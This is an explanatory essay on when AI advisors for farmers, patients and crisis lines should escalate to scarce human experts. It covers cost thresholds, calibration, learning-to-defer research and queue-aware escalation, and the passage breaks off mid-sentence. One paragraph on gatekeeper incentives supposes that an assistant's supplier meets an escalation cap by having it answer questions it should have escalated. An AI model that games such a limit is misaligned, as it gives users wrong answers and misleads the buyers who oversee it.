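# Designing handoffs from AI advisors to scarce human experts

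## What a handoff is and why a shortage of experts changes it

AI assistants now answer medical, emotional and farming questions for people who can seldom reach a doctor, a counsellor or an agricultural adviser. Some of those questions still need a human expert. A handoff is the process of passing a case from the assistant to an expert, and its design depends heavily on how many experts there are.

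Suppose a potato farmer with blight in the field asks a phone assistant how much fungicide to mix into the sprayer. The assistant has official guidance on potato blight, but the dose in its draft answer matches nothing in that guidance. The district's one extension worker, a field adviser for farmers, serves a thousand farms. Part of this example comes from a real test described in *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026), in which a Bengali farm-advice system drafted an answer to a potato-blight question with a dose ten times above the permitted range. A checking step deleted the sentence containing the dose and delivered the rest, which stopped a dangerous answer but left the farmer without a dose.

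### The terms

Escalation means the assistant passes a case to a human expert instead of settling it alone. Referral means the assistant tells the user to go to a person or service, whether or not the case information goes with them. A handoff is the whole transfer: the decision to escalate, the information sent, and a person's acceptance of responsibility.

The last element comes from hospital practice. The Joint Commission (2017), which accredits American health care organisations, defined a hand-off as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility achieved through effective communication", and described it as a real-time process between caregivers. With an AI assistant, one party is software and the other may not look at the case for hours, so it is easy to count a case as handed off when nobody has accepted it. A message in an unread inbox is only an escalation. When a farmer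 asks KrishokTech how to apply the herbicide paraquat, the system shows a safety notice and a one-tap link to a national farm call centre. This is only a referral, because nobody at the call centre has accepted the case and the farmer has to explain it from the start.

Triage is sorting cases by how urgently they need attention. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, such as treating bleeding in pregnancy as a routine question. Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is. Sudeshna Chowdhury, writing for the Indian development outlet IDR, quotes a woman who asked a chatbot whether she could take calcium in the morning and iron in the afternoon. A service that put her at the head of a doctor's queue would be over-triaging.

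Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. One way to estimate confidence is to generate several answers to the same question and count how many agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) use this signal in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, but warn that strong agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. The assistant escalates when its estimated chance of being right falls below a set level, called the escalation threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows formally that the right threshold depends on how harmful an error would be relative to the value of the expert's time. No threshold works well if the confidence estimates are badly calibrated.

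Expert capacity is the number of cases the available experts can handle in a given time. It is usually much smaller than you would expect from the headcount.

### What the assistant can do

Discussions of escalation often assume two choices, answer or escalate. There are at least six.

| Option | When it fits | For the farmer with blight |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The chance of being right is high enough, given the harm a mistake would do | Give the dose from the official potato guidance |
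| Ask a question | A missing fact would change the answer | Ask which crop has the spots |
| Answer in part and escalate | Part of the answer is safe and useful alone | Give non-chemical measures now and send the dose question to an agronomist |
| Hold the answer and escalate | Any part could mislead without the rest | Send the draft to an extension worker and tell the farmer when to expect a reply |
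| Send the user to emergency care | Someone's life or health is at risk now | Give the emergency number if someone has swallowed the chemical |
| Refuse | No responsible expert would help with the request | Decline to explain how to apply a banned product |

AI advisors should ask clarifying questions more often, because a question takes the user a moment and none of the expert's time. Of 200 real farmer questions about treatment that Reza and colleagues collected, 30 did not name a crop. Their system stopped on all 30 and offered a choice of crops. If it had forwarded them, an agronomist would have had to ask the same thing a day later. A question only helps if the assistant can use the reply. According to one prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a model should ask when at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. If every reading leads to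 the same answer, the assistant should give it. If the assistant cannot answer under any reading, asking only delays the escalation. Models do not do this well by default. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

The partial answer is easy to overlook because it looks like a compromise between answering and declining. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents hold back when they should, counts an agent as abstaining if it completes the safe parts of a task and blocks the problematic part. KrishokTech carries out half of this option by deleting the dose. The other half would be to refer the question about the dose to someone who can answer it.

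Holding the whole answer for expert review is safer but takes much more of the expert's time. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, built a Ghanaian pest-advice system that sends newly generated drafts to a local extension officer before the farmer sees them. In training sessions, officers reviewed 135 such drafts and made substantive changes to 19. Sixteen of those changes involved the choice or dose of pesticide, though often the officer was adding a local brand name or an exact dilution rather than correcting a dangerous error. Nobody could have known beforehand exactly which 116 drafts would need no substantive change, but the edits strongly suggest that officers' time is best spent checking the choice and dose of pesticide.

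Emergency care differs from the other options because it should bypass the expert queue. KrishokTech sends poisoning and self-harm cases to the national emergency number and farm-chemical cases to the call centre. A system can also combine options. In the paraquat case, the system refuses to give instructions and refers the farmer to people who can name a permitted alternative.

### Who counts as the expert

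The expert is whoever has the authority to settle the case and can do so better than the assistant. That may be a specialist, a general doctor, a nurse, a counsellor or an agronomist, and it is often someone with much less training than the word "expert" suggests.

*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example. It describes a chatbot for India's ASHAs, community health workers with three to four weeks of initial training who each look after about 1,000 people. ASHAs are frontline workers, people with limited training who are close to the user, but here they are the users themselves. When the chatbot finds no answer in its documents, it forwards the question to nurse-midwives, who have 18 months of training. A single nurse-midwife may not know the answer either, so the system collects several replies and uses the majority answer.

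Other services hand questions to different kinds of people. IDR describes a maternal-health chatbot, run by the nonprofit ARMMAN, that escalates to doctors and public health staff, and a chatbot for adolescent girls that connects them to a helpline staffed by people trained in sexual and reproductive health. In farming, Meera and Sulaiman, in *Public Agricultural Extension under Strain and Its Hidden Opportunity Cost*, propose three levels of staff for India: village-level workers as the first contact, generalist agriculture graduates above them, and district specialists who mostly support the other two and seldom meet farmers. A question can then stop at the lowest level able to answer it, which matters because very few people work at the upper levels.

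### How scarce the experts are

The best recent figures on doctors come from *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026). In 2023 the least developed group of countries had 3.8 doctors per 10,000 people, or one for about 2,600. The most developed group had 33.7, or one for about 300. Reaching even a moderate level of health coverage worldwide would take another 7.1 million doctors and 23.9 million nurses and midwives. Estimates of the shortage depend on the standard of care they assume. The World Health Organization (WHO) projects a much smaller shortage of 11 million health workers of all kinds by 2030, up from an earlier projection of 10 million. A shortage is not always caused by too little training. According to WHO's *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration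 intensify*, the African region has 46% of the health workers it needs, yet an estimated 943,000 trained health workers there were unemployed in 2024. A service that could pay some of them to review cases would add capacity that health systems aren't using.

When helplines are short of counsellors, people may wait minutes for a response or get none. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) briefing *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) reports that 988, the American suicide and crisis line, received about 7.4 million calls, texts and chats in the year to September 2025, 23% more than the year before. Counsellors answered 89 to 90% of calls, after about 30 seconds on average. By these figures, roughly half a million calls ended before a counsellor picked up, although some of those callers will have changed their minds or lost the connection. The monthly answer rate for chats varied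 between 77 and 95%, and the average wait for a text ranged from about one minute to nine. State answer rates for calls in September 2025 ranged from about 57% to 100%, according to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026). In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *'Serious pressure' for more urgent crisis services* reports an average wait of about four minutes for a phone response, with more calls going unanswered.

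Extension workers are the scarcest experts relative to the number of people they serve. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, cite ratios beyond 1:1,000 in many developing regions, and the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* puts most countries at one agent per 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. The thousand farms in the opening example are therefore at the low end of these figures. Published figures for Nigeria disagree. AIT's *Lack Of Extension Services Stunts Agriculture Development, Food Security In Nigeria* (2026) gives one agent per 10,000 farmers, while Trust Radio's *1 extension worker for 6,466 farmers worrisome* takes the figure in its title from a 2025 national review. Both ratios are far worse than the norms Meera and Sulaiman cite for India, which range from 1:400 in hilly areas to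 1:1,000 in rainfed areas.

The most detailed count covers one Indian state. *Vacancies of Agricultural Extension Officers in Uttar Pradesh* (Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare, December 2025) lists 31,248,673 farmers and 9,071 extension staff of all grades, or about 3,445 farmers for each worker. The district of Ghaziabad had one worker for about 1,160 farmers and Pratapgarh one for about 8,900, so a single statewide rule for escalation would suit neither. Of 303 posts for extension officers proper, 273 were vacant. Meera and Sulaiman describe field workers who spend much of their time on subsidy checks, farmer registration and data entry, so the ratio of workers to farmers overstates expert capacity.

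### Why "when in doubt, ask an expert" fails

The rule is prudent when experts have time to spare. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, if experts clear each escalated question before the next one arrives, a policy gains nothing by tracking the queue. When experts work more slowly, questions pile up and each new one can delay others. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) therefore includes two costs for every escalation, the expert's labour and the congestion it causes, and assumes that the congestion cost grows at least in proportion to the queue.

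Some rough arithmetic shows how quickly this bites. Suppose each of the 3,445 farmers behind an average Uttar Pradesh extension worker sends one doubtful question during a season of 100 working days. That is about 34 questions a day. At 15 minutes each they would take more than eight and a half hours, leaving no time for a single farm visit. If the worker can manage 20 a day, the backlog after ten days is about 140 cases, and a farmer who escalates then waits seven working days, whether the problem is a dying crop or a query about spacing. If the assistant settles four out of five of those questions itself, the remaining seven a day take less than two hours. (The question rate and the minutes are invented, but it takes quite optimistic values to make the problem go away.)

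Cautious lists of risky topics make a shortage of experts worse. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) classes pesticide dosage, disease misdiagnosis, food safety, eligibility for government policies, extreme weather and economic decisions about inputs as high-risk, and its procedure for them ends in refusal or escalation to a human. Each topic is a defensible choice, but together they cover a large part of what farmers ask about, so an assistant that escalated on topic alone would bury urgent cases under routine ones. Each unnecessary escalation makes other users wait longer. The same happens on helplines; officials told GAO that longer conversations on 988 leave counsellors less available for new texts and chats.

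Ramjee and colleagues faced this trade-off with ASHABot. The software they started from sent every chatbot answer to an expert for checking. Because nurse-midwives are overstretched, ASHABot forwards only the questions it cannot answer. In a pilot with 374 questions, it forwarded 75, which reduced the number sent to experts by four-fifths. However, it did not forward 9 inaccurate and 17 incomplete answers. The 75 forwarded questions still took considerable work, because the system seeks at least three relevant replies to each. Most of them arose from translation and transcription errors, so better language handling would have spared the nurse-midwives much of that work.

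Some escalations never connect the user with an expert, which is worse than a long wait for an answer. IDR describes a chatbot for adolescent girls that at first was meant to pass every question it couldn't resolve to a human counsellor over chat, but the girl was not always available when the counsellor came online. The organisation later replaced this arrangement with a live helpline open from 7am to 7pm.

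Telling the farmer with blight to "please consult your extension officer" helps very little if the officer has 3,445 farmers and no free day this month. The farmer gets no information to act on and will probably turn to a neighbour or the shop that sells the pesticide. A careful partial answer would say what the disease probably is, which non-chemical steps are safe to take today, and that the dose is still unconfirmed. If the answer named a product without a dose, the farmer might guess the dose, so the assistant should also withhold the product name until someone can confirm both.

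## Decide which cases an expert should see

A service that cannot escalate every doubtful question needs a rule for choosing among them, and the simplest rule compares two costs. Call the cost of an expert's review c_l (l for labour) and the cost of giving the user a wrong answer c_w. Assume for now that the expert is always right. If the assistant answers alone and has a chance p of being right, the average cost is (1 − p) × c_w, since a right answer costs nothing. If it escalates, the cost is c_l. Escalating is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

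p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. It depends only on how many times worse a wrong answer is than losing an expert review, so neither needs a value in money. If a wrong answer is as bad as losing four expert reviews, the assistant should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. At 20 reviews the threshold is 95%, and at 100 it is 99%. If a wrong answer is less bad than losing one review, the assistant should never escalate.

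*Act or Escalate?* proves two theorems about this rule. The first is that, for a perfectly calibrated assistant, this threshold is the only one that minimises the expected cost. At the threshold both actions cost the same, so any other setting sends some cases the more expensive way. (This assumes cases at every level of confidence. If no case falls between two thresholds, they do equally well.)

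The second theorem concerns an assistant whose confidence is off by a constant amount. If it is overconfident by ten points and its threshold is 95%, it escalates only when its true chance of being right is below 85%. If it is underconfident, it escalates cases it could have settled. The expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction. By the same algebra, each case wrongly answered or escalated adds a loss of c_w times the distance between the assistant's true chance of being right and the correct threshold, so mistakes near the threshold add little. Escalating a question that the assistant was certain to get right wastes one review, while answering one that it was certain to get wrong adds a much larger loss of c_w − c_l.

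### A day of 200 questions

Suppose c_l is 1 and c_w is 20, so the threshold is 95%. The assistant receives 200 questions a day, in three groups.

| Questions | Chance of being right | Cost of answering | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 98% | 48 | 120 |
| 50 | 90% | 100 | 50 |
| 30 | 60% | 240 | 30 |

Measured in lost expert reviews, the total loss is 388 if the AI answers everything and 200 if it escalates everything. Under the rule, it escalates the 80 questions in the lower two groups and answers the rest, which reduces the loss to 128. If it escalates only the 30 doubtful questions, the loss is 178. Many people would choose this option because 90% accuracy in the middle group sounds respectable, but it leaves five wrong answers a day in that group, each as bad as 20 lost reviews.

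Even the best policy here lets through an average of 2.4 wrong answers a day. Catching them would take 120 more reviews a day, or 50 per error, and the service has decided that preventing an error is worth only 20 reviews. Whoever sets that limit should know how many errors it lets through and be willing to defend that number.

Small biases in the assistant's confidence raise the daily cost substantially in this example. An assistant that is overconfident by six points rates the middle group at 96%, answers all of it and raises the cost from 128 to 178. An assistant that is underconfident by four points rates the easiest group at 94%, escalates every question and raises the cost to 200. Underconfidence is worse here because most of the questions are easy. Overconfidence harms users, who receive more wrong answers, while underconfidence gives experts more work.

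### Do the arithmetic outside the model

Writing the two costs into the assistant's instructions may not be enough for the language model to decide well which cases to refer. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven models with downloadable weights faced 2,291 multiple-choice questions. They could consult an expert of stated accuracy for a stated deduction of points. A right answer earned one point. In the harshest conditions, the deduction was at least 1.5 points, so even a right answer from the expert scored worse than a wrong answer from the model. All seven still consulted, at rates from 21% to 94%.

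Arithmetic was part of the problem. In a separate numerical task, the models were given the accuracy and cost figures and chose the better action on only 59 to 69% of trials. Giving them the expected scores already calculated raised this to at least 83%, but in real question answering, the same help made the models' own answers less accurate.

A more successful approach was to make the decision outside the model. A study by You and colleagues let eight models answer trivia questions or request an answer from a larger model, then applied the cost rule to the same answers. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. However, it did no better with a confidence estimate for each question than with the model's average accuracy, so all of the gain came from accounting for the costs rather than from identifying the hard questions.

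A service with scarce experts needs both. In the 200-question example, the assistant's average accuracy is about 90%, which is below the threshold, so a rule based only on that average would escalate every question, at a total cost of 200. Telling the three groups apart reduces that cost by 72.

### Allow for mistakes by the expert

Experts also make mistakes. If the expert has a chance q of being right on this case, and the expert's errors do as much harm as the assistant's, escalating costs c_l plus (1 − q) × c_w. It is worthwhile when

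q − p > c_l/c_w

With the costs above, escalating a question is worthwhile only if the expert's chance of being right is more than five percentage points higher than the assistant's. Suppose the experts are right on 94% of the middle group and 85% of the doubtful one. Escalating the middle group costs 110 and answering it costs 100, so the assistant should answer those questions itself, even though it gets one in ten wrong. It should still escalate the doubtful group, because escalating costs 120 and answering costs 240. The lowest total cost is 268, more than double the total with perfect experts.

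The same formula shows when a second opinion is worth having. In ASHABot's majority vote, for example, if each of three nurse-midwives is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The two extra reviews raise accuracy by nearly ten percentage points, so they are worthwhile only if preventing one wrong answer is worth more than about 21 reviews.

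Machine-learning research on learning to defer (that is, to escalate) compares the assistant with the expert instead of looking only at the assistant's confidence. It began with *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). Earlier work, known as rejection learning, let a model decline to answer for a fixed penalty, which gives the simple threshold rule. *Predict Responsibly* proves that this is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is the same on every example. In its illustration, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment passes those cases to a doctor who is even worse at detecting them. The model should answer those cases itself, despite its uncertainty. The paper also argues that if the doctor's decisions disadvantage one group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often for that group.

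*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a training method with stronger guarantees. The method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training rewards the correct answer on every example, and also rewards deferring on examples the expert got right. The paper proves that the ideal result of this training is a model that defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model is. A designer can add a penalty for each consultation.

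Training the model and the deferral rule together also lets a limited model concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model facing two groups of cases, of which the expert handles the larger one perfectly. If the model is trained alone, it tries to fit both groups and fits neither. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it learn to handle the smaller group and defer the larger one to the expert. This works well when experts are plentiful, but it would work terribly in a district with a single extension worker, who would receive most of the questions.

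Several later papers deal with the untidiness of real experts:

- **Differences between cases.** Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that the best assignment between two agents depends on the gap in their accuracy on each case. One of their language models was right on 47% of questions overall and the other on 32%, yet the weaker model did better on college chemistry. When capacity is limited, the best policy also puts a price on using each agent.
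- **Changes over the day.** Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A fall of that size in q would be twice the five-point margin in the example. Their method tracks the expert's recent record, and it beat a fixed rule in tests with simulated experts.
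- **Too few records of experts' decisions.** Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, adapt to a new expert from a handful of past decisions. Their ten simulated experts were perfect on some kinds of image and always wrong on others, which is much tidier than any nurse or agronomist.
- **Experts that are not people.** In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the expert is a stronger model, and the weaker one can hand over partway through an answer.

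The work by Saketos and colleagues is closest to the services discussed here because it combines a language model with human experts who have a queue.

A small service can use the main idea without training any of these systems. It can collect a sample of questions of each type, have a panel settle the right answers, and give the questions to both the assistant and the experts who would normally receive them. The difference in their scores is a rough estimate of q − p. If the experts are no better on some type of question, escalating those questions wastes their time, and the service should find a different expert or improve the assistant's sources.

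### Learn from human gatekeepers

Operations researchers studied the same decision among people well before there were AI advisors. They use the term "gatekeeper" for someone who sees the customer first and either tries to solve the problem or refers the customer to a specialist. In *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, Shumsky and Pinker (2003) assume that the gatekeeper's chance of success falls as problems become more complex. They then use the costs of treatment at each level to derive the referral rate that is best for the whole organisation.

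Shumsky and Pinker then add a difficulty that the cost rule leaves out, which is that the gatekeeper knows their own ability and how hard each problem is, but the organisation does not. They show that bonuses based only on referral rates do not always produce the best result, and that the organisation may also have to reward the number of customers served. The supplier of an AI assistant is in a similar position, because it often knows more than the buyer about where the assistant fails. If the contract limits escalations to 10% of questions, the supplier can meet that limit by letting the assistant answer questions it should have escalated. A buyer should therefore check the accuracy of the assistant's answers to questions it did not escalate.

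In the economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model of knowledge hierarchies in organisations, workers at the bottom learn to solve the common problems and pass the exceptions up to people who know more, which saves the experts' time for problems that only they can solve. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard estimate that such hierarchies raise output in the US legal industry by at least 30%. For an AI service, the model suggests that an expert should not have to keep answering a common question. If 15 of the 30 doubtful questions are the same question, an expert can approve one answer and the assistant can reuse it, provided the users' circumstances match.

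Human gatekeepers change their threshold for calling in an expert as their workload changes. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) analysed 16,355 births at a British maternity unit, where midwives decide when to call in a doctor. As the load rose from 0.39 to 1.90 patients per midwife, women whose labour had been induced became 14% more likely to have a doctor-led delivery. The midwives were on fixed salaries, so money does not explain the increase. An AI assistant does not tire, but many services put a frontline worker between the assistant and the expert, and that worker's threshold will probably change on busy days.

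Penalties for referral can also deter too many referrals or too few. Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021), in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, report that call-centre agents at an American bank had transfer rates ranging from 3.8% to 36.9% for the same kind of request. After managers tied transfers to bonuses and shifts, the median rate fell from 13.6% to 8.9% within six months. In laboratory experiments, people who paid a fee for each transfer reduced their transfers by more than the fee justified. The language models tested by You and colleagues, however, barely responded to the cost. A service that uses both people and software as gatekeepers can't assume that the same incentive will work on both.

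### Put a value on a death or a lost crop

The rule works well only if c_w is set well, and c_w is the hardest number to choose. *Act or Escalate?* treats both costs as known and fixed, but acknowledges that in practice they may be uncertain or vary with context.

Designers can start by asking experts how many routine reviews they would give up to prevent one wrong answer of a given kind. Their answer is the ratio c_w/c_l, and it can be approximate. In the 200-question example, every ratio between 10 and 50 leads to the same decisions, so a panel split between 15 and 40 doesn't need to settle on one number.

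When the possible harm is death, it helps to separate how bad the outcome is from how often a wrong answer leads to it. Suppose a panel would spend 100,000 reviews to prevent one death, which at 15 minutes each is more than twelve years of full-time work. Suppose also that one wrong answer in 50 about stopping a prescribed medicine in pregnancy leads to a death. Then c_w is 2,000 reviews and the threshold is 99.95%. (Both numbers are invented, and the second is something a service should try to estimate from medical evidence.)

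When experts are scarce, the hours they spend on one question are taken from other patients, some of whom may also die without attention. Some people will object that a life should not be weighed against working hours, and I think this objection is strongest when the hours would otherwise go to paperwork. Treating c_w as infinite sets the threshold at 100% and sends every question where a life is at stake to the expert, which hides the loss to other patients without preventing it.

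The share of a household's yearly income at stake is a better measure of a lost crop than the amount of money. A family that loses its only field may lose a year's food and go into debt, while a large farm with the same loss has a bad season. The measure should also include harm to others, such as a worker who sprays the wrong dose.

The operator should not set c_w alone, because it pays for the reviews while users suffer from the wrong answers, and so it has a reason to set c_w too low. It would be sensible for the organisation that employs the experts to state what a review costs, and for a panel of users and either clinicians or agronomists to set c_w. The operator should publish the resulting thresholds. If nobody sets these values, the model's default behaviour determines which cases reach an expert, and that behaviour differs widely between models.

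### Combine fixed categories with thresholds

Many services avoid these numbers by listing topics that always go to an expert. Such a list is easy to explain and audit, and it does not depend on the assistant's confidence. It also suits decisions that need an expert's authority. A prescription, for example, is not valid without an expert's approval, even if a model would very likely have written the same one. The drawback is that these lists grow, as the agricultural one described earlier did.

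The best argument for fixed categories is that nobody can verify that an assistant meets a very high accuracy threshold. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant is right more than 95% of the time, a service needs about 60 checked answers in a row without an error. That number grows quickly as the potential harm increases, because more harmful errors require a higher threshold.

| Question | Reviews worth giving up to prevent one error | Threshold | Correct answers in a row needed |
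|---|---|---|---|
| Row spacing | 2 | 50% | 5 |
| Non-chemical treatment of blight | 20 | 95% | About 60 |
| Pesticide dose | 200 | 99.5% | About 600 |
| Stopping a prescribed medicine in pregnancy | 2,000 | 99.95% | About 6,000 |

Few services can check 6,000 answers to one type of question, and a 99.95% confidence score means little without such a check. A service could combine the two approaches by giving each category its own c_w, and therefore its own threshold. If the service cannot show that the assistant meets a category's threshold, that category always goes to an expert, as long as the expert does better than the assistant. The category can stop going to an expert automatically once enough checked answers show that the assistant meets the threshold.

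Fixed categories also protect against repeated errors. The cost rule minimises the average cost, so it counts a thousand separate mistakes the same as one mistake repeated to a thousand farmers. The repeated mistake is worse if it destroys a district's whole crop in the same week. A high confidence score doesn't prevent this, because the assistant may give the same high score every time it repeats the mistake.

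For the farmer with blight, this means the assistant can recommend removing infected leaves after a modest check, but it sends an unconfirmed dose to an agronomist however confident it is. The Ghanaian extension officers' edits support this division. If the assistant referred every pesticide question, agronomists would also have to answer questions about storing a sprayer or reading a label, which would leave them less time for questions about doses.

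## Adjust the threshold to the number of experts

With a 95% threshold, the assistant in the 200-question example escalates 80 questions a day. If the experts can review only 20 a day, the backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 600 cases after ten working days, which is 30 days of work. The threshold was right for a service that can always get another review for the price of the labour, but a service with a fixed number of experts has to choose which 20 questions they see each day.

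### Choose 20 questions out of 80

Suppose again that the experts are always right and that we measure losses in lost expert reviews. The same 20 reviews can produce very different totals.

| Use of the 20 reviews | Total daily cost |
|---|---|
| None, the assistant answers everything | 388 |
| 20 questions from the 90% group | 368 |
| 20 picked at random from the 80 below the threshold | 323 |
| 20 of the 30 questions in the 60% group | 248 |

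Reviewing a question in the 60% group avoids an expected loss of 8, because the assistant has a 40% chance of being wrong and a wrong answer causes a loss of 20. Reviewing one in the 90% group avoids an expected loss of only 2. Picking questions at random, which is roughly what happens when experts take whatever arrives first, increases the expected loss by 75 a day for the same amount of work.

The shortage also lowers the effective threshold. A review still costs 1 in labour, but using it on one question means it can't be used on another, where it could have avoided a loss of 8. Replacing c_l with 8 in the cost rule gives 1 − 8/20, so the threshold falls from 95% to about 60%. Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price. Here it is 7, the loss of 8 that one more review would avoid minus the labour cost of 1. A manager can use this number when deciding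 whether to hire. Ten more reviews a day would reduce the total cost by 70, but the next 50 would reduce it by only another 50.

Wu and colleagues set a fixed penalty for using each agent, which works in the same way. The best policy subtracts each agent's penalty from its expected accuracy on a case, then gives the case to the agent with the higher result. If the expert is at least as accurate as the AI on every case, the expert gets the cases with the largest gap in accuracy until capacity runs out.

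A service seldom knows in advance the right penalty for assigning a case to each agent, so the algorithm estimates it with a running tally. An agent's tally rises when it gets more than its share of cases and falls when it gets fewer. In one test, the algorithm divided 2,000 medical images from one hospital between two image classifiers trained at two other hospitals. With an equal split, the error rate was about 23%, and the algorithm beat random assignment at every split tested. An optimistic benchmark reached 16%, but it had already learned each classifier's strengths from the test images and had no capacity limits.

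### Rank cases by the loss a review would avoid

Now suppose that ten of the 120 easy questions concern poisoning, such as how long to keep children out of a sprayed field, and that a wrong answer to one of them causes a loss of 1,000. (Actual poisonings bypass this queue.) The assistant is 98% likely to be right on each, so a service that ranks cases by uncertainty would put them last. But a 2% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 20, compared with 8 for a question in the 60% group. The poisoning questions should therefore get ten of the 20 places, and the 60% group the other ten. The total expected loss is then 324, compared with 444 if the most uncertain questions take all 20.

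Scarce reviews should therefore go where they avoid the largest expected loss. If experts make mistakes, the loss avoided is (q − p) × c_w, where q and p are the expert's and the assistant's chances of being right. Reviews also differ in length, so the ranking should use the loss avoided per minute. Reviewing one poisoning question takes 45 minutes and avoids a loss of 20, but reviewing three 15-minute questions from the 60% group avoids a loss of 24 in the same time.

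Social media platforms face an extreme version of this problem. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms commonly send reviewers the borderline posts, whose predicted harm falls between two fixed scores. Lykouris and Weng show that this can waste reviews. The AI predicts only the average harm of each type of post, and harm varies much more within some types than others. A review is most useful where harm varies widely between cases, even if the average is not borderline. In farming, for example, most questions about yellow leaves may concern a harmless shortage of nutrients, while a few concern a disease that will destroy the field.

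Ranking works better when there are several cases to compare. When Wu and colleagues assigned cases from a bank's marketing campaign records 100 at a time instead of one by one, errors fell slightly but consistently. Very large batches did worse because the algorithm had to wait longer to learn from the results. An advice service could sort its non-urgent cases two or three times a day.

### Let the threshold move with the queue

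A fixed threshold of 60% suits an average day. On a quiet day it leaves experts idle, and during a pest outbreak it sends them far too much. The queue model of Saketos and colleagues instead sets the threshold from the current backlog:

1. **Confidence level.** In their tests, the language model answers each question 20 times, and the number of answers that agree with the most common one gives one of 21 confidence levels.
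2. **Backlog.** The system counts the questions already waiting for an expert. If the queue is full, it cannot escalate.
3. **Costs.** Besides the costs of a wrong answer and a review, each question in the queue adds a holding cost for every round that it waits.
4. **Decision.** The system escalates only if the expected cost of an error is greater than the marginal cost of escalation. The marginal cost is the expert's time plus the expected increase in future costs from making the queue one case longer.

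The 200-question example can show why the threshold falls as the backlog grows. We assume that each day of waiting adds a loss of 2, and at first we count only the new case's own wait.

| Cases already waiting | Wait for a new case | Cost of escalating it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 1 day | 3 | 85% |
| 60 | 3 days | 7 | 65% |
| 80 | 4 days | 9 | 55% |

The 90% group is no longer worth escalating when the wait exceeds half a day, and the 60% group when it exceeds three and a half days. Escalating cases up to these limits is an expensive mistake, even though it looks sensible. Thirty questions from the 60% group arrive each day and the experts clear 20, so the backlog grows to about 70 cases, where escalating another is barely worthwhile. The experts still review only 20 cases a day, the same as with a short queue, but the 70 waiting cases cost 140 a day. That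 cancels the whole benefit of the reviews and brings the total back to 388, the same as with no experts.

The model of Saketos and colleagues avoids this because its marginal cost includes the delay that each new case causes to later ones. They prove that this cost never falls as the queue grows, so the threshold never rises.

In a simulation by Saketos and colleagues, the threshold depended strongly on staffing. The simulated language model answered about 68% of questions correctly by itself. When the researchers raised the experts' chance of clearing a waiting question each round from 20% to 100%, the average threshold rose from 27% to 87.5%, and the share of correct answers rose from 77% to 99%. The average queue was always shorter than one question, even with the slowest experts, because the system escalated fewer questions when experts were slower.

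An AI may suddenly become less reliable, as an AI farm adviser could if a new crop disease appeared. *Operating Imperfect AI* shows that the system should then escalate more and accept a longer queue for a while, since retraining a model can take hours or weeks. Unfortunately, a new disease is also likely to bring more questions.

The paper also proves that above a certain load, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing forever. Suppose a service promises that an agronomist will check every pesticide dose. If it gets 25 dose questions a day and can review only 20, the backlog grows by five a day, however it handles its other questions. It has to find more reviewers, let less specialised staff approve the common doses, or stop recommending doses.

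Small services may not need to solve the full model. In *Customer Service Operations* (2026), which models gatekeepers, a simple rule of transferring customers when the waiting room is half full did nearly as well as the best policy across a range of arrival rates. An advice service could try a similarly simple rule, such as a 95% threshold while the expert queue is shorter than half a day and a 60% threshold when it is longer, with a limit on queue length.

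### Keep learning which answers to trust

To apply any of these rules, a service needs to know how often the assistant is right at each confidence level. It usually learns this only from the cases its experts review. This selective feedback can make an early mistake permanent.

If the assistant is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, there is a 22% chance that the first three answers the experts check will all be correct. A system that uses the average so far would then estimate its accuracy at 100% and stop escalating questions at that level. It would get no more feedback on them, so it would never correct the error. Wrong answers at the start do much less damage, because a low estimate leads to more reviews, which correct it.

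Saketos and colleagues tested a "greedy" system of this kind. They ran it 100 times on competition mathematics with the same small language model and settings. The extra loss from poor decisions ranged from 11 to 10,658, where a wrong answer counts as 1. The runs that escalated less tended to do worse.

Their own algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids the problem by using a pessimistic estimate. For each confidence level, it counts how many answers the experts have reviewed (n) and what share were right (a). It then finds the lowest accuracy q that is still reasonably consistent with this record, which is the smallest q for which

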